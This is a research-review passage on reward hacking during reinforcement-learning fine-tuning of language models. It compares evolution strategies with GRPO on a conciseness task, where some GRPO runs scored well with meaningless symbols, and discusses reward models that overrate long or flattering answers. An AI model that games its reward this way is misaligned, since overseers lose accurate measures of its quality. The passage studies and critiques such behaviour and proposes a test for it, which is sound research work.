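A KL-divergence penalty during training can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking in reinforcement learning, describes one setting where training without a strong penalty already suppressed the hacking. Raising the penalty removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulls the model back towards the base model's mix of genuine and hacked answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

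### Does ES hack rewards less than reinforcement learning?

Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies (ES) are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. They base this on an experiment that trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions concisely. The reward depended only on how concise an answer was, so a short string of nonsense could score well.

They compared ES without any KL-divergence penalty with GRPO at several penalty strengths. The averages and standard deviations over four runs were:

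| Method | Conciseness reward | KL divergence (nats) | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, smaller perturbations | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
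| ES, larger perturbations | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short answers made of meaningless symbols. The averages exclude the models that did this, so the first two rows show only the runs that went well. ES reached similar or higher rewards without reward hacking, stayed closer to the base model and varied much less between runs.

These results support the claim for this task, but GRPO also avoided hacking with a penalty of 0.0167 and scored almost as high as the best ES setting. The practical advantage of ES here is that users don't have to find the right penalty. None of the eight ES runs showed hacking, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence).

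Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that ES optimises the average reward of many perturbed models, so a hack that works only for one exact set of weights would score worse than a robust solution. They also argue that GRPO is more likely to discover hacks because, unlike ES, it samples every token at random, and a single odd symbol can be enough to produce one.

Both explanations are plausible for nonsense symbols, which the base model rarely writes. They are less reassuring about scoring errors that small changes to the weights can exploit. If a reward model overrates long or flattering answers, many small changes will make answers longer or more flattering, and ES will favor those changes because they raise the score.

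Qiu and colleagues still list a lower tendency to hack rewards as an advantage of ES on their 2026 conference poster, but no other group appears to have tested this claim directly. Others have tested the related claim that ES stays closer to the base model. Hoy and colleagues found a small advantage for ES on Countdown, where it moved the model by 0.21 nats and GRPO moved it by 0.38. The advantage disappeared when they trained on several tasks in sequence. Training on mathematics changed the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found that divergence from the base model kept growing during ES training but did not grow consistently during GRPO training. They attribute this difference to GRPO's penalty.

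Neither study used a reward that was easy to hack, so they don't contradict the conciseness result. A direct test could train ES and GRPO on the scores of a small reward model and measure quality with a stronger one, as Khalaf and colleagues did for best-of-N. If ES is less prone to reward hacking, models trained with it should get higher scores from the stronger reward model than GRPO's at the same proxy score. The test should include some scoring errors that only strange answers can exploit and others that ordinary answers can, because Qiu and colleagues' explanations predict a clear advantage for ES only on the first kind.
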